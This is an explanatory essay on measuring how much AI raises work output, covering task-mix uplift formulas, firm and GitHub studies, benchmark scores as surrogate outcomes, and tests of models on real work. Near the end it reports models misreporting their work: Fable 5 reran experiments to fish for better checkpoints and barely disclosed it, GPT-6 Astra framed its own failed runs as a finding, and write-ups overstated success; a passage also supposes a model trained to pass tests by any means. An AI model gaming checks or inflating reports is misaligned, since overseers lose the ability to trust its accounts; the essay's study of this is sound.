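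Suppose a trial finds that people work 1.8 times as fast with model C as with model B. This measures the effect of a better model on people who already have a good one. It doesn't measure how much faster they are than people with no AI. Researchers could try to link several comparisons. If another trial finds that people work 1.5 times as fast with model B as with model A, then they should work 2.7 times as fast with C as with A. But this works only if both trials use the same kind of work and the same measure of speed, and by the time C arrives, people may have stopped doing the tasks that researchers used to compare A with B. Estimating the speedup over working without AI also still requires at least one trial in the chain to include a group that works without it.

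## From time saved on tasks to value and output

In the coding trials described so far, researchers compare how long a task takes with and without AI. Outside a trial, people also decide which tasks to do, and AI changes that decision. A developer who can build a small program in ten minutes instead of a day will probably build more of them. This task substitution complicates the transport formula, which depends on the target's mix of tasks. A company's records from before and after it had AI give different mixes, and the mix will change again when the tools improve, so no fixed set of weights describes the company's work in all these periods.

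### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR therefore separates three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is the time the tasks people did before AI would take without it, divided by the time they would take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI, including any they still do by hand. Uplift in value is the value people produce with AI divided by the value they produce without it, when they can choose their tasks in both cases.

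In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and completes four documents and four pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review), each of which takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, they complete four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks now take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on them is 8/6 = 1.33. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 by hand, so the uplift on them is 12/8 = 1.5.

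Uplift in value is between 1.33 and 1.5 if the engineer always picks the most valuable mix of tasks that fits into the day, and if doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value. With AI, the engineer could finish the old tasks in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of each, producing 1.33 times the old value. The mix the engineer chooses must be worth at least that much. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in eight hours, for two thirds of its value. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old mix must have been worth at least as much, and the new value is at most 1.5 times the old.

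Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the same thing for any number of tasks:

Σ t⁰ⱼx⁰ⱼ / Σ t¹ⱼx⁰ⱼ ≤ uplift in value ≤ Σ t⁰ⱼx¹ⱼ / Σ t¹ⱼx¹ⱼ

Here t⁰ⱼ is the hours that task j takes without AI and x⁰ⱼ is how often a person does it, while t¹ⱼ and x¹ⱼ are the same quantities with AI. The left side is uplift on old tasks and the right side is uplift on new ones. The result goes back to a 1924 paper by Konüs on the cost of living, which uses prices instead of hours.

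How easily documents and pull requests can replace each other determines where the value falls between the two limits. METR uses value = √(documents × pull requests), a simple Cobb–Douglas function. With this function, the engineer does best by splitting time evenly, however fast coding becomes. The engineer's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, so the uplift in value is 1.41.

The three measures move apart quickly as AI gets better at coding. METR works out the first two rows below, and the others follow from the same formulas:

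| Coding speedup | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 20 times | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.5 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

Uplift on old tasks can never reach 2, because half of the old work gets no help, while uplift on new tasks has no limit. For a tool that makes coding only 1.2 times as fast, all three measures would be between 1.09 and 1.10, so the choice of measure hardly mattered when the tools were weak, but it matters a great deal now. METR thinks the developers in its two trials probably chose tasks somewhere between the old mix and the new one, which makes those results harder to interpret.

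The order can fail if people choose their tasks badly. They choose based on how much they think AI helps, and they may also use it to practise for later. Suppose AI makes a pull request take 1.2 hours, but the engineer enjoys using it and now spends six hours a day on pull requests. The engineer then produces two documents and five pull requests a day. Uplift on old tasks is 8/8.8 = 0.91, uplift on new tasks is 7/8 = 0.88, and value falls to √10/4 = 0.79 of what it was, lower than either uplift figure.

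### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it much less work, and that is worth far less than the work it would have taken by hand. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes. But this person had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that the apps were not worth months of work.

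Suppose an app takes 100 hours to build by hand and 1 hour with AI. If someone builds it only after getting AI, it must be worth more than 1 hour of that person's time and less than 100. If it is worth 3 hours, the person gains 2 hours. Uplift measured on new tasks would include a 99-hour saving for the app, while uplift measured on old tasks would leave the app out.

Cunningham and Whitfill describe this with a demand curve, which shows how many apps a person would build depending on how many hours each one takes. As the time per app falls from 100 hours to 1, an app worth 60 hours to the person becomes worth building once the time drops below 60, and by the end it gains them 59 hours. An app worth 3 hours becomes worth building only once the time drops below 3, and gains them 2. The total gain is the area under the curve between 1 and 100 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac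 tasks are common and partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

### The limits of Hulten's theorem

Economists often estimate the gain in value with Hulten's theorem, which needs only the old shares of time:

ln(uplift in value) ≈ Σ sⱼ ln gⱼ

Here sⱼ is the share of time people spent on task j before AI, and gⱼ is the factor by which AI speeds it up. For METR's engineer this gives 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35, or an uplift of 1.41. The answer is exact because the formula assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on each task, as in the Cobb–Douglas case.

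Other cases depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly people shift towards a task when it becomes relatively cheaper. It is 1 for Cobb–Douglas, lower for tasks that complement each other and higher for tasks that can replace each other. With a fivefold coding speedup, Hulten's formula gives 2.24 whatever the elasticity. The correct figure is 1.91 if the elasticity is 0.5, and 3 if it is 2.

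The formula also needs the right speedup for each group of tasks. According to METR, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used it to estimate that Anthropic's chatbot Claude raises overall productivity by about 17%. People regularly used Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and it seemed to cut the time for that work by 80%, a fivefold speedup. The calculation is 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18.

METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, even though one might expect using the old mix of tasks to make it too low, because people also substitute within each group. A translator may send Claude the paragraphs it handles well and keep translating contracts by hand, so the requests in Claude's logs don't represent all of the translator's old work. If only a quarter of the old work in these groups went five times as fast, and the rest went no faster, the estimate would fall to about 4%.

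### A survey, a set of transcripts and a count of merged code

In its survey of technical workers, METR asked about value as well as speed. The median answer for speed was 3x, but the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. For one of these, respondents estimated how long it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, which is close to the definition of uplift in value. On the one question that METR repeated for other years, the median was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5x by March 2027.

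Task substitution could produce a gap of about this size. In the table above, an uplift of 3 on new tasks corresponds to 2.24 in value. METR had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the other 90%, the uplift on the week's tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, but the website may add little to the academic's research.

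People asked about value can still misjudge their own speed, as developers did in METR's first trial. The answers also conflict. METR designed one question so that its answers would be roughly the reciprocal of those to another, but they weren't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains.

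METR studied 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the parts that succeeded. To measure the time spent with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several agents were running. METR's range of about 1.5 to 13 is the estimated time by hand divided by the time with AI.

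This is uplift on new tasks, and only on the tasks that people did with Claude Code. Someone who codes 4 times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has an uplift of 2.5 on the whole day's tasks. In the Cobb–Douglas case, their uplift in value is 2.

Some of the work was probably also worth much less than the time it would have taken by hand. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and said that, without AI, they would have skipped the equivalent of 3.5 of them. If those 3.5, which made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand, were worth nothing, a fourfold speedup would shrink to about 2.1 times. The model also tended to estimate longer times than people did in the 34 cases where METR compared them. The person with the largest speedup ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

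Thomas Kwa, of METR, started instead from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and the Cobb–Douglas function applies, they still spend half their time coding, so they must be coding 8 times as fast. The uplift in value is then 8^0.5 = 2.83.

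The elasticity of substitution makes surprisingly little difference to this result. The uplift is 2.75 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 2.91 if it is 2. In the first case, researchers will have moved time from coding to everything else, so the eightfold rise means they code about 23 times as fast. In the second, they will have moved time towards coding, so the same rise means they code only 4.8 times as fast. The difference in uplift is small partly by luck, because the elasticity matters least when output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

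The share of time spent on coding matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is 8^(1/3) = 2 if the share is one third, and 8^(2/3) = 4 if it is two thirds.

Kwa also considers whether the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for their tasks. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, gives a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of about 2.1. Some of the remaining code may be barely useful, such as a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI makes such code 25 times as fast to write, it can be worth producing even if it has only a twenty-fifth of the value of ordinary code that would take as long by hand. Researchers may also write more code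 because it has become more fun. Kwa still thinks the uplift at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

| Source | Estimate | Closest quantity |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, speed question | 3 | Uplift on new tasks |
| METR's survey, value questions | 1.4 to 2 | Uplift in value |
| METR's transcripts | About 1.5 to 13 | Uplift on new tasks done with Claude Code |
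| Kwa's calculation | 2.83 | Uplift in value |

These results could all be consistent with an uplift in value of around 2 for people who used AI heavily in the first half of 2026. The agreement is weak because the results concern different people and none of them measures value directly. The survey relies on people's opinions of their own work, and the other two estimates rely on assumptions about what extra code is worth.

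### From code to finished software

Another way to value extra code is to measure how much of it ends up in finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this with records from 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare changes at firms that had adopted with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. The difference is the effect of adoption if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because the timing of adoption depended partly on how long security and legal approval took.

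After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured output by counting completed projects and completed issues (pieces of work that the firm has put into use). Both rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from no change, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Larger issues could have hidden some growth in output, but they found no sign that the average issue had become longer.

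They trace the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes. This extra work for colleagues offset some of the time developers saved writing code. Chen and Stratton also found no clear effect on employment.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied individual developers. In an interview for MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says developers report doing a day's work in minutes. The study covers more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub. For each person who adopted an AI tool, the researchers found a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. This table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

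| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

For developers who also had autonomous agents, the combined effect of all the tools was 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

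Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make it look more useful than it is. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that their commits settled about 23% higher. Even if busy periods caused all of that increase, they would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for agents.

These percentages need care when applied to a company, because they average each person's own percentage change. Agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter, so a firm of very active developers should expect a gain closer to the lower figure. The result for releases covers only people who had released software in the weeks before adopting the tool, so it leaves out anyone who released something for the first time because of AI.

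Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and coordination. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is the percentage by which the next stage grows when the earlier one grows by 1%, for small changes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and human effort. The results for autocomplete fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files and, after four more steps, 1.09 times as many releases, close to the 1.10 that Demirer and colleagues measured.

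In this model, even unlimited code would produce only 1.59 times as many files and still about 1.09 times as many releases. Agents did better than that, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who saves time writing code can spend it reviewing, so a real bottleneck may be less severe.

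App releases can increase without a matching increase in use. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may simply not have found them. Some may also be useful mainly to their makers, which ratings don't measure.

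### When everyone has the tool

Giving an AI tool to one worker can raise that worker's output by much more than giving it to everyone raises output per worker. In a hypothetical team, ten developers each submit 10 pull requests a week, and their reviewers can handle 110 in total. If one developer gets AI and submits 15, the reviewers can handle the new total of 105, and that developer's output rises by 50%. If all ten get AI, they submit 150, but the reviewers can still handle only 110, so the team's output rises by 10%.

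A randomized trial in this team could miss the problem. If five developers get AI, the team submits 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 125 pull requests. If the reviewers handle the same share of everyone's work, 88% is completed. Developers with AI complete 13.2 each and the others complete 8.8, so the trial finds an uplift of 50%. But part of that difference arises because the developers without AI, who used to complete 10, now compete for the reviewers' time. Randomizing whole teams would avoid this if the teams don't share reviewers.

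Comparisons over time can also miss effects that reach everyone. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after AI agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, whereas Chen and Stratton found slower reviews in firms. But reviews changed in the same way for 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. If AI caused part of those trends, for instance because developers everywhere were using it privately, the comparison would subtract that part of its effect.

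Widespread AI use can also weaken the free components that most software relies on. Volunteers and small companies maintain these components, and many of them benefit when users deal with their projects directly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that AI reduces this contact. One developer who asks an AI instead of visiting a project's website makes no difference to its maintainers, but if most developers do so, maintainers may have less reason to continue, and everyone's later work could become harder.

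Other resources may not grow with the workers' output. AI research, for example, needs computing power as well as researchers. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research is roughly proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if every researcher at a company became 2.83 times as productive with the same total computing power, research would go 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

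Giving everyone the tool can also remove a bottleneck. If AI helped the invented team's reviewers handle 150 pull requests a week, the team's output would rise by the full 50%. Few companies would reorganize their reviews because one developer had a new tool, so a study of individual users would probably miss this gain.

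## Whether benchmark scores predict finished work

Few companies can run a trial before they choose an AI model, so they mostly go by benchmark scores. A model that solves more test problems may also finish more real work, but you can't tell that from the score alone. Slow code reviews and other bottlenecks can also cancel part of any gain.

A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured result used in place of the one that matters. Trials of heart drugs also use surrogates. They often measure blood pressure because it takes years to see who has a heart attack. Medical statisticians have worked out when it is safe to rely on a surrogate.

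### What makes a good surrogate

The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). A valid test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the real outcome. The main condition for this is

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

where A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone had should tell us nothing more about the outcome.

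Suppose a company is replacing an old coding model with a new one. S is whether a piece of code passes automated tests, and Y is whether the company can use it. Prentice's condition then requires that code that passes is equally likely to be usable whichever model wrote it, and that the same holds for code that fails. In this invented example, each model attempts the same 100 tasks:

| | Old model | New model |
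|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 60 | 75 |
| Passes and is usable | 45 | 40 |
| Fails but is usable | 4 | 2 |
| Usable in total | 49 | 42 |

For both models, code that passes is far more likely to be usable than code that fails. Yet the new model scores 15 points higher than the old one and produces seven fewer usable pieces of code. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It happens here because 75% of the old model's passing code is usable but only 53% of the new model's is, perhaps because training rewarded the new model for passing tests by any means.

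Patients have died because of this paradox. Doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats are more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

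Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) proposed a more flexible approach in *The Surrogate Index*. They combine several surrogates into one prediction of the outcome, using two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that recorded the surrogates but not the outcome. The other recorded both, but needn't include the treatment. The analyst uses the second set to estimate

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

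which is the average outcome for people with surrogates s and background features x. The analyst then computes h for everyone in the experiment and compares its average in the two arms. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment over the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

This works if the surrogates and background features together meet Prentice's condition and predict the outcome equally well in both data sets. In the coding example, an index built from the old model's record would predict 0.75 × 75 + 0.10 × 25 ≈ 59 usable pieces from the new model, but the true number is 42. Adding a reviewer's rating of the code might fix this, if the rating captures whatever the tests miss.

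To meet Prentice's condition, a benchmark score would have to reflect everything about a model that affects finished work, including how fast it is and how easily its users can spot its mistakes. The surrogate index requires less, but it needs records that link scores to finished work for models similar enough to the new one, and hardly anyone keeps them. Doctors measure blood pressure in the patients who take the drug, but a benchmark score comes from other tasks with no user present. Even a perfect surrogate on those tasks might therefore fail to predict finished work in deployment.

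A weaker but more practical check is to compare many pairs of models and see whether the pairs with bigger differences in score also have bigger differences in finished work.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. Developers hadn't chosen when to lose the model, so Hua could compare the same people with and without it.

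Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model used. Hua searched GitHub for these lines and found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua compared the groups' merge rates, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Hua used difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton did with firms, subtracting the controls' change in merge rate from the Fable 5 users' change. The main estimate compares the suspension with the average of the three days before it and the two weeks after it. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

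To check the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5's release, when nobody had the model either. If the assumption holds, the difference should be near zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with the assumption but larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades, comparing the week before each release with the week after.

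| Upgrade | Rise on SWE-Bench Pro, in points | Change in merge rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |

The weighted average change is −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). If anything, merging fell more when scores rose more, but five noisy estimates could easily show that pattern by chance. Developers chose whether to upgrade, and those who didn't also merged slightly less after most releases. Subtracting their change gives −1.1 points, with a wider interval of −3.1 to +0.9.

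### How far could the merge rate have risen?

The Fable 5 users merged about 92% of their pull requests during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only about 8 percentage points. The upper end of Hua's interval, 4.3 points, is about half of that.

Developers didn't use Fable 5 for every pull request even when they had access to it. It accounted for 82% of the pull requests in the main sample in the first three days, but only 27% in the two weeks after access returned, when Anthropic was limiting how much subscribers could use it. Adjusting for this, Hua estimates that using Fable 5 for a pull request raised its chance of merging by 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. An 8-point increase would bring the merge rate to about 100%, so the suspension data can't rule out that using Fable 5 gets nearly every pull request merged that would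 otherwise have failed.

The upgrades are better evidence. Developers had merged 95% of their pull requests in the week before an upgrade, so that rate could rise by at most 5 points. Even the interval that allows for the trend among other developers rules out a rise of more than 0.9 points. Giving each developer equal weight raises that limit to 2.5 points, half of the maximum possible rise.

A more basic problem is that most merges here show only that the developer was satisfied. Hua checked a sample of 2,019 pull requests and found that the developer who opened the pull request had merged it in 95% of cases, and that nobody else had approved it in 90%. The typical wait before merging was under half an hour.

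A better model could save such a developer a lot of time without changing the merge rate. Suppose someone spends an hour correcting Opus 4.8's code before opening a pull request, but only 20 minutes correcting Fable 5's, and merges both. Hua's data doesn't include the correction time or any attempts the developer gave up on before opening a pull request.

Hua tried other outcomes with more room to change. About three quarters of pull requests merged within an hour, and that share didn't change with the upgrades (0.0 points, −1.9 to +1.8). Among pull requests that ran automated checks, the share with a failure changed by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). This is probably the most informative of the extra results because it doesn't depend on the author's opinion, although developers can fix failures before they open a pull request. The number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4%, but the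 interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, which includes gains that many companies would pay for.

Hua suspects that the main reason for the result is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model can already do. Developers may take time to hand over harder work, because they first have to find out which tasks they can safely delegate, and they had only three days before the suspension. Hua found no sign that developers gave newer models harder tasks in the week after an upgrade, but a week is a short time to change habits.

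Hua's study is good evidence that an 11-point lead on a benchmark doesn't translate into anything like an 11-point rise in the share of work that gets merged. It also makes a large, immediate rise in that share unlikely after a typical upgrade. It can't show whether developers saved time, wrote better code or would eventually have taken on harder projects, so its title overstates the result. The study compares benchmark scores with merges, and both are only proxies for useful work.

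Newer models do seem to finish more of the tasks that older models usually fail. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models automate substantially more of this work than their predecessors. These results are compatible with Hua's, because an outcome that starts near zero has far more room to rise than one that starts at 95%.

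### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A stricter outcome is whether someone else would accept the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that takes real issues from open-source projects and checks solutions with automated tests. Five models wrote the code, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which pull requests came from AI.

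The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the highest acceptance rate that could be expected, and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. A model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' work was 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

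The adjustment may overstate the models' performance, because it corrects for maintainers rejecting good code but not for their accepting bad code. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are good, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They accept 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 10% = 33.2% in total, and dividing that by 0.68 gives an estimate of 49%, above the true 40%.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these faults, and points out that the models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. The gap therefore applies to first attempts that weren't revised. All five models are old now. METR found some evidence that the gap was widening, but that evidence mostly disappears when the analysis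 includes only models that led the benchmark when they were released.

The data also cast doubt on whether test results meet Prentice's condition. On the automated tests, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take a person 39 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When maintainers judged the work, the estimates fell to 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 6 minutes for Claude. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but it also found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which would explain the reversal. A buyer who looked only at the test scores could have chosen the model whose code was harder to merge.

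Developers in Hua's study merged over 90% of their AI-assisted pull requests, while maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written pull requests that their own projects had once accepted. "Merged" evidently means different things in the two studies. Hua's developers accepted their own work after fixing whatever they wanted to fix, whereas METR's maintainers reviewed AI-written code that they had no part in producing and that nobody had edited.

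### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried the same thing outside software by giving models its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and made one attempt at each task without help.

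*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. But Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

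A score can therefore rise a long way before any task is finished. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. The independence is a simplification, since real mistakes tend to occur together.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% still fails most of its tasks. Improving from 90% to 99% raises the share of tasks it finishes from about a third to nine tenths. If real work is anything like this, finished work will lag behind benchmark scores for a while and then catch up quickly. A partly finished task can still be useful if a person can correct it faster than they could do the whole task from scratch.

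Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but the score then leaves out work that models have already taken over.

Newer models haven't changed the overall result. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of benchmark results, up from 166 for Fable 5.1. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that neither model met the standard for an employee, although they lead that index. Because no model has met the standard, a pass/fail result doesn't show how much closer the new models came.

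Epoch's other test, InnovationEval, covers a whole research project. Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their methods with one from a paper by human researchers, published too recently to be in either model's training data.

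GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% if we compare results after similar training times and leave out gains that came from repeating runs until one looked good. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. It also repeated nearly identical runs, in its words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned this only in passing in its write-up. Both write-ups made the work look more successful and more original than it was, so anyone using the work would have had to check everything.

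Fable 5 solved 80% of SWE-Bench Pro but failed to match a published human discovery in InnovationEval. However, InnovationEval has covered only one research problem so far, and matching a published discovery is hard. Most human researchers would also fail to do it within a fixed budget, and Owen and Bye don't report how often humans would fail.

Results on a narrower test are much better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives models a research problem and lets them choose the experiments, while a separate AI, the same for every model, writes the code. On eight such problems, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in InnovationEval's main test, which may explain part of the difference. But choosing good experiments for a given problem is only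 one stage of research. Having the right idea wasn't enough in InnovationEval either, where GPT-6 Astra couldn't fully reproduce the human paper's gains even though it had probably seen the paper in training.

### When the user stands in between

In the tests so far, the model did the work itself or helped someone who could judge the result. A patient who consults a chatbot often can't judge it, so the model's score may not predict the outcome even when the model is right. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, compared with about 34% for people who consulted a chatbot.

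Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) divide this 61-point gap into three parts in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*. Replacing a doctor's description of the case with a patient's accounts for 12 points, and replacing a single question with a conversation accounts for 19. The remaining 30 arise because the patient, not the model, has to end up with the right answer, which they call decision mediation.

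The size of each part probably depends on the order of the changes. A vague description should do less harm in a conversation, where the model can ask questions, than in a single message. But the last step fits the trial's data well. Subtracting 12 and 19 points from 95% leaves 64%, which is close to the 65.7% of conversations in which GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition.

If the model names a relevant condition in 64% of conversations and users name one in 34%, users pick up the model's suggestion in roughly 53% of the conversations where it makes one. If that rate held, a model that always named a relevant condition would lead about 53% of users to name one. The trial's odds ratio implies that roughly 48% of people without a chatbot did so, so on these assumptions a perfect benchmark score would give an uplift of about 5 percentage points. A better model might also explain itself more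 clearly, and users would then pick up more of what it said, but a test that grades only the model's answers wouldn't measure that.

Raman and colleagues distinguish assumptions about the task from assumptions about outcomes. Researchers can check the first kind with records of conversations, but they can check the second only by watching what people do. The paper proposes that benchmark designers publish a card listing both kinds. A hospital would compare the card with its own situation, test the task assumptions first because that is cheaper, and then run a trial to test the outcome assumptions. The card would make the hospital less likely to overlook the patient's effect on the outcome, though it wouldn't show how large that effect is.

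Having another AI play the patient would be cheaper. Bean and colleagues also tried this, but the simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people. They used older models, and simulations may have improved since, but showing that would require another comparison with real people.

### Breast-cancer screening

AI has done better in medicine where a trained specialist uses it for a narrow task. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half of the women, AI sorted the X-ray images by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, while for the other half, two radiologists read each image without AI.

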